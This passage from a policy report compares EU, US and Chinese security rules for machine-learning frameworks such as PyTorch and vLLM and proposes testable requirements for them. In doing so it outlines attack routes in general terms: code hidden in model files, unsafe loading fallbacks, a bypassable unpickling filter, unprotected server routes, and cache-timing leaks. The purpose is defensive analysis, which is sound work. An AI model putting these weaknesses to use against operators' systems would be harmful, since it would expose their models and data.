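The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is directly binding throughout the EU. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which includes all the frameworks described so far. But it applies only when someone supplies the product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.

#### When free software counts

The Act can apply even to software that is given away. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, a supplier can be acting commercially if it charges more than its costs for support or uses free software as a platform for selling other services. Open-source software that its makers do not monetise is outside the Act, even if companies donate money, their employees contribute code, or the software has regular releases. Hosting a package on a public index does not by itself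 bring it under the Act, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it.

The Act defines two roles that matter for frameworks. A manufacturer develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An open-source software steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products meant for commercial use and keeps them viable.

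NVIDIA sells a supported version of Triton Inference Server as part of a paid software package, so it is very probably the manufacturer of that version. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray for others to build on, which closely matches the description of a steward, although the Linux Foundation may be the one that legally holds the role. A student who publishes an inference engine as a hobby is neither a manufacturer nor a steward. Ray may involve both roles, since Anyscale sells products built on Ray while the foundation hosts the free version.

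#### What stewards must do

Article 24 gives stewards three main duties. They must:

- have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities
- cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market
- report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents, as far as they are involved in developing the product or the incident affects systems they provide for its development

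Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking any of these rules.

The Act's technical requirements do not apply to stewards, so the PyTorch Foundation does not have to change any defaults in vLLM, publish attestations or stop using pickle. Lawmakers had a good reason to exempt stewards from these requirements, because a foundation earns nothing from software it gives away and could stop releasing it if the burden were too great. But the exemption leaves the strongest duties with companies further along the supply chain, which have less control over the code.

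#### What manufacturers must do

A company that sells an office server with vLLM already installed is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the parts it downloaded for free. Article 13 requires the company to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including open-source components that nobody supplied commercially, do not compromise the product. The recitals suggest checking a component's history of security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases, or testing it further. A database check can go wrong if an entry names the wrong package, like the entry that named "pytorch" instead of "torch".

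If the company finds a flaw in vLLM, it must report it to vLLM's maintainers and fix it in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainers where appropriate. This could be the Act's most useful provision for frameworks, because it sends reports and fixes back to projects that many companies depend on.

Annex I lists the essential requirements, which apply according to the risks of the product. Several bear on the attacks already described:

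- The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale.
- It must have a secure configuration by default.
- It must protect against unauthorised access and limit its attack surface, including external interfaces.
- It must protect programs, commands and settings from tampering.
- The manufacturer must distribute updates securely and provide them free of charge, normally for at least five years.

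Of the rules in these instruments, the requirement for secure defaults most clearly addresses the dispute over Ray. A commercial product with login off by default now looks difficult to defend. A manufacturer could argue that its product is intended for private networks and needs no login there, but the Act requires it to consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. After two publicised campaigns against open Ray clusters, a manufacturer would struggle to call an exposed cluster unforeseeable.

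No rule specifically addresses pickle or any other file format. A manufacturer whose product runs code from a model file might break several of the general requirements, but an inspector would have to argue this from broad terms such as "attack surface".

The five-year period is awkward for software that changes this quickly. At one release every two weeks, vLLM will have about 130 new versions in that time. The manufacturer can either keep moving to new versions or copy security fixes into an old one. The Act calls for security updates to be separate from new features where technically feasible, but vLLM's fixes usually arrive in ordinary releases. A manufacturer may be allowed to support only the latest version if customers can upgrade for free and without paying to adapt their systems.

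The manufacturer must also draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. For the office server, a list that included vLLM but left out PyTorch could meet this minimum, because PyTorch is a dependency of vLLM. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list. Frameworks are not among the "important" products that face stricter assessment, so most manufacturers can assess their own conformity.

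#### Reporting and dates

Article 14 requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability in its product if attackers are actively exploiting it. The manufacturer must also report severe incidents, including any that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. Reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team.

The October attack on LiteLLM fits this definition. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October. The company sells an enterprise version, so it may well count as a manufacturer if it supplies customers in the EU. If so, it had to send a first warning within 24 hours, by about 13:00 on 22 October, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, by 24 October. A final report would be due within a month of that notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is instead due within 14 days of a fix or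 workaround becoming available.

Article 71 sets the dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess conformity |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' reporting duties, including for products already on the market |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including secure defaults, due diligence and SBOMs |

The rules are less clear about when stewards must start reporting. Article 14 names only manufacturers, and the article that extends it to stewards does not apply until 11 December 2027. On a literal reading, a foundation that learns of an attack on its framework before then has no duty to report it.

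Products placed on the market before the last date must meet the technical requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Manufacturers can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches.

The Act has one large gap for inference frameworks. The secure defaults in Annex I generally don't apply to a company that runs vLLM on its own servers and sells the model's answers through a website, because such a company usually supplies a service rather than a product. Other EU laws on network security may cover the company.

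### The AI Act and its draft standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets cybersecurity requirements for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system behaves. Where appropriate, they must also address AI-specific attacks and weaknesses: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

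The general duty covers an open port in a framework, because outsiders can exploit it, but the list of specific attacks mostly doesn't cover such vulnerabilities. Article 25 widens this gap. It requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs, but exempts those who publish tools and components under an open-source licence. A provider can therefore demand documentation from a vendor of closed inference software but not from vLLM's maintainers.

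Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. A training framework holds the weights, so protecting the model should include protecting the framework, though the article doesn't mention frameworks.

The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 December 2027, partly because the supporting standards were not ready. Those standards include CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), which went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026 and is planned for publication on 12 January 2027. Following it will be voluntary, but if the Commission cites the final version in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed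 to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

The draft standard "focuses exclusively on AI-specific cybersecurity aspects". Conventional security of the underlying software and infrastructure still applies but is out of scope, so a provider could meet every requirement in the draft and still run an inference server without a password. The earlier evidence suggests that most framework flaws are conventional, so most of them would fall under other rules.

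CEN-CENELEC define a "model deserialization attack" as one that hides code in a model and triggers it when a program loads or runs the model. The examples include Lambda layers, as in Keras, and the definition mentions metadata, which covers settings files that name code. This is the most precise description of the problem in any of the European texts. However, the draft's list of contents groups protective measures under the five categories of Article 15 and a clause on generative AI, with no clause specifically for deserialization. Such attacks would fit best under poisoned components or model flaws.

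The Cyber Resilience Act closes part of the gap. Its Article 12 treats a high-risk AI system that is also a product under that Act as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. One assessment then covers both the general rules on secure defaults and updates and the AI-specific rules.

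### NIST's development practices and control overlays

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the technical guidance. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* explains that the institute's guidelines are voluntary for private organisations. Federal agencies, however, have to choose security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue.

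#### SP 800-218A

NIST SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adds AI-specific recommendations to the Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218), a general set of practices for people who write software. The additions are for organisations that produce AI models, build them into systems, or buy those systems.

The recommendation that mentions frameworks directly is task PS.3.2, under which a model's producer should track the origin of the model and its components, including the "training libraries, frameworks, and pipelines" used to build it. Other recommendations are to publish hashes or signatures for models, and to check the integrity and origin of any acquired model and scan it for malicious content before use. Scanning is useful, but PickleScan's failures show why it shouldn't be the only defence.

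The additions cover development but not the operation of finished systems, so they do not address an operator's open inference port. Of the American texts, the older and more general SP 800-218 is the best fit for framework maintainers. Its practices apply to any software producer and include secure default settings, a way for users to verify releases, and a process for receiving and fixing vulnerability reports. The maintainers of PyTorch or vLLM could adopt them without waiting for an AI-specific document.

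#### The control overlays

An overlay adapts SP 800-53 controls to a particular situation. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) describes a series of overlays that NIST is writing for AI systems. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS on 20 October 2026 to comply with an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage. The planned use cases are generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

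Only an outline exists in any detail. NIST (2026) issued it in January for a workshop, and it covers predictive AI, with examples such as forecasting when machines will break down. It assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's controls for systems of moderate importance. Three of the controls it discusses mention machine learning frameworks:

- CM-02, on baseline configuration: an organisation should consider including frameworks and libraries in the record of its approved setup.
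- CM-04, on the effects of changes: the analysis should extend to frameworks, libraries and containers.
- RA-05, on vulnerability scanning: scanning should take account of frameworks and of specialised libraries that change often.

These are sensible additions, but they appear in each control's explanatory discussion and leave the requirement unchanged. The outline also suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. It doesn't make clear whether a routine vLLM update counts as a significant change. If it does, an operator who installs every release would scan at least every two weeks.

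The outline also lists controls that NIST may add later, including provenance, component authenticity, process isolation and restricting inputs to approved formats. An organisation could use the last control to accept safetensors files and reject pickle files, if it or NIST decides that a model file counts as an input.

NIST planned to release the first two drafts for public comment by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. As of 20 October, NIST's project page listed no draft newer than the January outline. The volume for AI developers would be more relevant to maintainers. NIST (2025) suggests linking the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A, but only if resources allow.

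### The Defense Department's guidance and procurement rules

In March 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from seven other countries issued non-binding guidance on AI supply chains for organisations that develop or deploy AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes it as a revised and expanded version of an earlier publication. NSA lists it as an information sheet dated 13 March.

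*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, in the copy from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ), gives the most direct recommendation on file loading of any of the Western texts. It advises organisations to use file formats that cannot run code or that hold only weights, and to switch on safe-loading options such as a weights-only flag. This closely describes safetensors and PyTorch's restricted mode, and a security team could apply the advice the same day.

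The guidance adds that these methods "rarely have significant downsides". That is about right for publishing and loading finished models, but too optimistic for training checkpoints and many older files. The guidance also puts the responsibility on the people who load files. It doesn't recommend that framework maintainers make the safe option the default, which would protect users who never read guidance.

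NCSC-NZ also recommends that organisations require suppliers to provide both an SBOM and an AI bill of materials, and to report vulnerabilities when they discover them. An organisation can put these requirements in a contract with a company, but an operator who downloads SGLang for free has no such contract and has to rely on the project's maintainers to do these things voluntarily.

A short part of the guidance covers AI software, but its advice would suit any software. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, it warns about packages with deceptively similar names and recommends integrity checks, malware scanning, testing, SBOMs, limited privileges and regular patching.

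Binding rules for defence contractors may follow. The annual US defence policy law for the 2026 financial year contains two relevant sections. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, from a public collection of AI laws, one covers the defence department's own AI security and lists model serialization attacks and supply-chain attacks among the threats, which is unusual for a law.

The other section concerns AI that the department buys. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* shows that the department must develop risk-based security requirements, drawing on NIST's documents and extending CMMC, its certification programme for contractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must write these requirements into its procurement rules, so that they bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. A contractor that runs vLLM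 for the military could therefore eventually have to show an assessor how it has configured the software.

SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported in August that the Department of Defense had suspended Phase II of the certification programme, which was due to start on 10 November. Contractors' self-assessments continue. The suspension could well delay new AI requirements that depend on the programme.

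### The instruments compared

The table compares the instruments on four subjects. The Cyber Resilience Act has two rows because its duties for manufacturers and stewards are very different. Only the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act are binding.

| Instrument | File loading | Network defaults | Release integrity | Vulnerability handling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | No specific rule | No rule on defaults; access controls for interfaces and pipelines | Hashes for model components; secure supply-chain processes | Disclosure policy; updates where possible |
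| TS 104 033 | Model integrity check recommended | Only authenticated parties may use the platform | Secure boot; little on packages installed later | Borrowed from a consumer-device standard |
| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers | General duties only | Secure configuration by default | Protection from tampering; secure updates; SBOM | Fix, disclose and report; support normally for five years |
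| Cyber Resilience Act: stewards | None | None | None | Security policy; reporting in some cases |
| AI Act, Article 15, and draft prEN 18282 | Draft defines deserialization attacks | General duty in the Act; outside the draft's scope | Poisoned model components; ordinary software outside the draft's scope | General resilience duty; ordinary software outside the draft's scope |
| SP 800-218 and 218A | Check and scan acquired models | Secure default settings | Hashes or signatures; record of training frameworks | Disclosure and repair process |
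| NIST overlays (outline) | Possible control on approved formats | Frameworks in the baseline configuration | Possible controls on provenance and authenticity | Scanning that includes frameworks |
| Joint guidance of March 2026 | Non-executable formats and safe-loading options | Limited privileges; no specific rule on defaults | Hashes, signatures and SBOMs | Patching; reports from suppliers |

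## How do Chinese standards treat frameworks?

Chinese policy treats frameworks as a separate layer of the AI industry, and TC260's latest official list of AI risks names them. But China seems to have no national standard on the security of training and inference frameworks. Chinese officials also worry that a foreign government might cut off China's access to the software, a concern that is much less prominent in the European and American rules.

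### Frameworks in the 2024 guidelines

MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set out which AI standards China intends to write. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued them with three other government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They divide the AI industry into four layers:

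- **Basic:** computing power, algorithms and data
- **Framework:** deep learning frameworks and tools for developing models
- **Model:** technologies and products such as large models
- **Application:** the use of AI in particular industries

PyTorch clearly belongs in the framework layer. vLLM and SGLang are harder to place because the definition covers tools for developing models but not software for running them. The guidelines cover inference and deployment under standards for large models.

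The government wanted more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Those planned for development frameworks would cover the frameworks' functions, interface protocols, ways of describing a neural network, and model compression. Others would cover how well frameworks and chips work together.

Such standards mainly help products from different suppliers work together. If two frameworks describe a network in the same way, a developer can move a model between them without rebuilding it. A standard for model files could also improve security, because it would have to specify whether a file may contain code. If it allowed only numbers and a fixed list of mathematical operations, a file could not name an attacker's function, as a pickle file can. The guidelines include no such restriction.

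A separate part of the guidelines covers safety and security, for which Chinese has a single word, 安全. Its subjects include data, algorithms, models, systems, testing and applications, but it does not name frameworks. A committee could put a framework standard under system security, but the guidelines do not specifically call for one.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes China's national cybersecurity standards. It had published more than 400 by April 2026 and was working on over 80 more, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* by SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China.

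TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and possible responses. "Framework" here means a scheme for managing risk, not software. The document is not law, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as more of a "toolbox". But TC260 prepares it under the CAC's guidance, so companies in China have good reason to read it.

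TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers development software under "Risks from AI systems". It warns that toolkits, development interfaces and execution platforms may contain "logical flaws and vulnerabilities", and that someone may have planted a backdoor in them. It advises developers, service providers and users to consider the supply-chain security of their software and tools, track vulnerabilities and fix them promptly.

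TC260's recommendation is sensible but very general. An organisation that follows PyTorch's security notices and installs the fixes is doing what it recommends, but one with an open Ray cluster might also think it complies, because Anyscale disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability.

Version 2.0 followed in 2025. SESEC reports that it gives detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. Its governance measures include open-source and supply-chain security, according to Geopolitechs.

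TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 3.0 is much more specific about software. Its entry on component risks names development frameworks, computing frameworks, execution platforms, communication libraries, and operator libraries, which supply the mathematical operations that models use. The entry doesn't name inference servers, but they probably count as computing frameworks or execution platforms. The possible problems are flaws, vulnerabilities, backdoors, poor reliability, and bad configuration.

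Two of these additions, communication libraries and bad configuration, correspond to attacks that have already happened. The ShadowMQ flaws involved pickled messages sent over ZeroMQ, a communication library. Bad configuration would cover an open Ray cluster, so an assessor could object to the cluster without first settling the dispute over whether Ray itself has a flaw.

However, version 3.0 does not give framework developers a separate set of duties. Its guidelines are for people who develop models and algorithms, build and deploy AI applications, operate them, or use them. Baidu and Huawei develop both models and frameworks, so the guidelines cover part of their work, but a team that only maintains an inference server has no obvious set to follow.

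In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says China still lacks routine professional testing for backdoors in open-source components. Both LiteLLM attacks showed that testers will need to examine the packages people install as well as the source code.

### Mandatory and recommended standards

Chinese national standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and those with the prefix "GB/T" are recommended. Under China's Standardization Law, companies may not sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard. The law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, safety and national security. Companies can ignore a recommended standard unless a regulation or contract requires it.

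Recommended standards can have considerable influence even though they are nonbinding. In June 2026, TC260 proposed changes to its recommended standard on personal information. *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*, by Li and Zhou, predicts that the changes will shape enforcement. A regulator deciding whether a company took reasonable care can use such a standard as a checklist.

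The standards' influence also has limits. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's translation of the recommended standard for generative AI services, includes a note expressing doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter measures on Chinese AI companies, which compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

TC260's recent work covers most of the AI stack. Digital Policy Alert's *China* lists a practice guide on the security functions of AI chips, and China Briefing describes a draft on grading the security of AI applications. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) is the Chinese text of the security standard for generative AI services.

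| Subject | Status | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI accelerator chips | Practice guide | Adopted January 2026 |
| AI computing platforms (GB/T 45958) | Recommended standard | In force February 2026 |
| Generative AI services (GB/T 45654) | Recommended standard | In force November 2025 |
| Grading the security of AI applications | Draft national standard | Out for comment July 2026 |
| AI agent applications | Mandatory standard | In preparation |

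### The standard for computing platforms

SAMR's *GB/T 45958-2025* (2025) is the closest of these to a framework standard. It defines a computing platform as the hardware and software that support developing and operating AI applications, and it divides the platform's security functions into three layers, for resources, scheduling and application support. Further clauses cover identities, logs, monitoring, audits and risk management.

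ETSI's TS 104 033, published nine months later, has the same subject and a similar structure. This is probably not a coincidence, since Huawei is listed first among the organisations that drafted the Chinese standard, and an agenda from SESEC (2026) shows that Huawei's chief AI security expert is also vice-chair of ETSI's committee on securing AI. ETSI puts deep learning frameworks in its application enabling layer, so the most likely place for them in GB/T 45958 is the application support layer.

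The Chinese standard assigns responsibilities to platform, data, model and application providers. Suppose a hospital in China rents a cluster for a chatbot that runs on vLLM. The company that owns the cluster is the platform provider, the laboratory that trained the model is the model provider, and the firm that built the chatbot is the application provider. vLLM's maintainers have none of these roles. If the cluster's owner installed vLLM, the owner would presumably be responsible for vLLM's security. If the chatbot firm installed it on a bare rented machine, responsibility is less clear, and the two companies should settle it in their contract.

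### TC260's plans and its AI working group

In January 2025, TC260 asked for comments on a draft AI Security Standards System, a plan for the standards China needs. According to SESEC, the plan matches standards to the risks in version 1.0 of the Governance Framework, including risks to AI systems. Version 1.0 put toolkits and execution platforms in that category, so a standard for AI frameworks would fit there.

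TC260 formally set up a working group on AI security, WG9, at a meeting in Zhuhai that began on 31 March 2026. The group surveys existing standards, proposes an overall plan and writes new standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which develops the LMDeploy framework. The 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and Amazon, which have also developed frameworks, so WG9 has access to people who know this software well.

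So far the group has worked on subjects other than frameworks. Its spring agenda includes agents, AI that generates code, human-like chatbots, government use of large models, training data and the protection of minors. Training and inference frameworks (训练推理框架) do not appear in any of the titles. SESEC counted eight new proposals at the meeting, but the agenda lists only six, so the subjects of the other two are unknown.

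*重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reports on a later WG9 meeting in July, where the group discussed security guidance for AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. The group also discussed the mandatory standard for AI agents, which SAC had added to the national plan in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). China Mobile leads the drafting.

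Some objections to the agent standard would partly apply to frameworks. Some critics told SESEC's observers or the meeting that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent", and that binding rules on such immature technology could hold back innovation. Frameworks are easier to define, since most engineers would agree that PyTorch and vLLM are frameworks. But vLLM changes every two weeks, so a mandatory standard that detailed its features would soon be out of date.

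A mandatory standard would also be hard to apply to the people who write the code. The PyTorch Foundation distributes its software for free from outside China, and most contributors have no business in China that authorities could regulate. Chinese authorities could more easily hold companies responsible for the copies they install or sell, much as the Cyber Resilience Act does with manufacturers in Europe.

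### Dependence on foreign frameworks

TC260 often treats supply-chain security as the risk that a supplier will stop supplying. Version 1.0 says that export restrictions and similar measures by "certain countries" could cause "significant risks of supply disruptions for chips, software, and tools". Version 3.0 adds services to the list. Tampering comes under other headings, such as backdoors in components.

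Tampering and loss of access need different defences. Checking the signature on a copy of PyTorch helps an operator reject one that has been tampered with, but doesn't help if new releases stop arriving. Keeping an old copy in China lets the operator continue working, but without new fixes.

Cutting off access to PyTorch would be much harder than cutting off access to chips. Its source code is public, its licence lets anyone copy and change it, and installed copies would keep working. NVIDIA's CUDA software, which PyTorch needs on NVIDIA's GPUs, would be easier to cut off because most of it is proprietary.

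Chinese developers could more easily lose their place in the project. In October 2024, the Linux kernel's leaders removed about a dozen developers with Russian connections from the list of maintainers, citing legal compliance. Russians could still download and use the kernel, but those developers lost their official role in approving changes. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel, is also the parent of the PyTorch Foundation. A similar decision about China could exclude Chinese maintainers from private discussions of new flaws, so they would learn of them only when everyone else, including attackers, did.

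Losing access to GitHub and PyPI would delay fixes as well. An operator cut off for six months would miss about 13 versions of vLLM. Someone outside the restrictions would probably copy new versions to a server in China, but operators would then have to trust that server. Many Chinese developers already download Python packages from local mirrors, which are faster. A mirror normally supplies both the package and the hash that pip compares it with, so an attacker who controlled the mirror could replace both. Operators can guard against this by checking packages against hashes from PyPI itself, but those hashes would be difficult to obtain during a cut-off.

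China has its own frameworks to fall back on, and the best known are Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. Both are open source, and Huawei develops MindSpore closely with its Ascend AI chips. Huawei also maintains software that lets PyTorch run on Ascend, because so many models and tools already depend on PyTorch. A company that switches from PyTorch to a Chinese framework has to convert its models, replace PyTorch-only tools and retrain its staff. The common interfaces and model descriptions planned in the 2024 guidelines would make switching cheaper, which may be their main contribution to security in TC260's sense.

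A domestic framework is not necessarily harder to attack. PaddlePaddle's ordinary save function has long used pickle, as PyTorch's does. LMDeploy and KTransformers, the latter from researchers at Tsinghua University, both had the pickle flaw found in vLLM. PyTorch also has many more users and outside researchers looking for bugs than MindSpore. A company that keeps MindSpore ready in case it loses access to PyTorch must update both, and could easily neglect the one it hardly uses.

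## What should a framework security standard require?

A framework security standard needs to cover both how the software handles files and messages and how its developers work. Existing texts cover developers' practices much better. OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) is a good model for the wording because each of its 64 requirements uses "MUST" and most are specific enough for an outsider to check. But the requirements concern a project's accounts, releases and documents, and none limits what a model file may do or which ports a program opens.

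Twenty-one requirements, in four groups, would address most of the failures described so far. The last column of each table lists a document that already calls for or offers the measure, or "Inferred" if the requirement follows from an incident instead.

### Loading a model

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Test | Cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe loading: by default, the framework must not run code that a model file contains or names | Malicious pickles, settings files and templates | Load test files that each try to create a marker file; none may appear | Some old checkpoints stop loading | PyTorch, as advice to users; inferred as a default |
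| No silent fallback: if safe loading fails, the framework must stop with an error | Loaders that try again with ordinary pickle | Damage a file so that safe loading fails, and check that nothing in it runs | Some files that used to load will fail | Inferred |
| Specific consent: permission to run a model's code must name the model and version | Libraries that accept every model's code | Approve one model and load a second; only the first may run code | Automated systems need an up-to-date list | Inferred |

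The tester needs a test file for each route of attack, such as a pickle, a TorchScript file, a settings file that names a function, and a chat template. Testing only for known dangerous functions isn't enough. In March 2026, SGLang replaced ordinary pickle on its exposed channels with a filter called SafeUnpickler (SGLang, 2026). In July, CERT/CC reported that the filter's list of banned functions was incomplete, so attackers could bypass it and run commands without logging in.

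A fallback is dangerous because the attacker can choose to trigger it. According to the same notice, SGLang could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted loading when it updated a model's weights from a repository. PyTorch 2.10 had a similar problem with .pt2 files, which hold exported models. In *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, ez-lbz (2026) explained that a setting inside the file or an error during loading could make PyTorch use ordinary pickle. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* noted that the project had not yet responded to the proposed fix.

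If developers can grant permission for one model at a time, they can keep an old checkpoint working without switching the protection off entirely, which is what the text-to-speech program did.

### Running the framework

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Test | Cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticated channels: the framework must verify the sender before it unpacks a message that can run code, load files or change weights | ShadowMQ, LMCache and open Ray clusters | Send each type of message without a key | Every machine needs the key | Ray's token system; otherwise inferred |
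| Complete login: once an operator sets a key, every route that uses or changes the model must require it | Routes that bypass the key | List the running server's routes and call each without the key | Some existing scripts break | Inferred |
| Local-only default: until the operator chooses otherwise, ports must accept connections only from the same machine | Accidental exposure | Start every mode and try each port from a second machine | Extra setup for clusters | Inferred |
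| Closed fetching: the server must not fetch a web address in a request unless the operator has allowed the site | Access to internal services | Send the address of a test service on the private network | Operators maintain a list of sites | OpenVINO |
| Resource limits: the server must reject a request before it exceeds a stated limit | Memory exhaustion | Send small files that expand, and measure memory | Some genuine large files fail | vLLM |
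| User isolation: one user's request must not alter another's answer or reveal its prompt | Corrupted answers and timing leaks | Compare a request's answer and delay with and without an attacker present | Less reuse of cached work | vLLM, as an option |
| Least privilege: the framework must run without administrator rights and give each process only the credentials it needs | Stolen keys after a break-in | Plant a fake key in the main process and search the others | Someone has to list the credentials | vLLM, as advice |
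| Plain errors: replies must not contain internal names or memory addresses | The Triton takeover | Send malformed requests and search the replies | Debugging requires the server's logs | Inferred |
| Logs: the server must record logins, model loads and changes to settings, and be able to send the records elsewhere | Attackers who delete their traces | Perform each action, delete the local log and check the copy | Storage, and care with private data | ETSI, for operators |

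Authentication is becoming more practical for Ray, whose documentation says that version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Operators who don't opt out have to give every machine and client the same token. The tokens never expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted over HTTP, so an eavesdropper could copy one. Ray's *Security* guide still tells operators to keep the cluster on an isolated network.

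vLLM's *Security* guide describes all communication between machines as insecure by default. For traffic between GPUs, where encryption may be too slow, the framework could instead check a key once, when two machines connect, which would add nothing to later exchanges. An attacker who could alter the traffic would still be a danger, so the private network would remain necessary.

vLLM's API key protects fewer routes than an operator might expect. The guide's list of unprotected routes includes `/invocations`, which lets people use the model without the key, and `/update_weights`, which may let them alter it. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) also describes a flaw, fixed in version 0.22.0, that let requests bypass the key on protected routes. Testers therefore need to send malformed requests as well as ordinary ones.

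Testers also need to check which ports are actually open, because a framework may not follow its configuration file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM channel that operators could assign to a private address. PyTorch opened the port on every network interface anyway, so a tester who read only the settings would have missed the exposure.

Some inference servers already have safer defaults. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* says that its server does not fetch images from web addresses unless the operator allows the site. According to PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe, later versions required a token by default and stopped people from adding models after start-up. These changes addressed the main weaknesses behind ShellTorch, so the developers evidently found them practical.

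#### Setting limits and separating users

vLLM now rejects images of more than about 179 million pixels by default. The 50,000-by-50,000-pixel image described earlier is 14 times too large. However, the default also allows one request to ask for 16,384 separate answers, although the guide suggests 64 or 128 for public servers. A server can have a limit on paper that is too high to protect anyone, so the test should check whether other users still get answers.

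Isolation is more awkward to require because it gives up the speed gained by sharing cached results between users. When a prompt has the same opening as an earlier one, reusing the cached results produces the first token sooner, so an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins and measure the delay to check the guess. The guide cites research in which eight tokens were enough for an attacker, given one cached and one uncached prompt, to tell which was which 99% of the time.

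vLLM lets an application attach a secret value, called a salt, to each request, and only requests with the same salt share cached work. Suppose that 100 users' prompts all start with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions. Without salts, the server may have to process those tokens only once. With a separate salt for each user it processes them 100 times, or 100,000 tokens in total. A council whose staff all have access to the same information could reasonably use one salt for everyone, but a company serving competing law firms could not.

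Salts don't separate all user data. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a vLLM feature that stored users' data under an identifier the caller supplied. Another caller could reuse the identifier and interfere with the first request, so testers should also try reusing identifiers.

Least privilege also requires changes to defaults. When vLLM uses Ray to run on several machines, it copies almost all the main process's environment variables to the workers, including any access tokens. Operators can exclude variables by name, but they have to think of each one. An allowlist, which would copy only the listed variables, would be safer, although some starts would fail because an operator forgot a setting that the workers need.

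### Releasing the framework

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Test | Cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected pipeline: release builds must start on fresh machines without shared caches, and other jobs must not be able to read publishing credentials | PyTorch's build machines, Ultralytics, LiteLLM in March | Propose a harmless change that looks for a dummy credential and writes to the cache | Slower builds | PyTorch |
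| Two-person approval: no single account or token may publish a release or switch off this rule | LiteLLM in October | Try both with the most powerful account | Urgent fixes wait for a second person | OpenSSF, for code changes; otherwise inferred |
| Matching attestations: each file must have a signed record of its source and build, and its contents must match that source | Tampered packages | Add a stray file to a trial release; the pipeline must stop | Difficult for large compiled packages | OpenSSF, for signatures; otherwise inferred |
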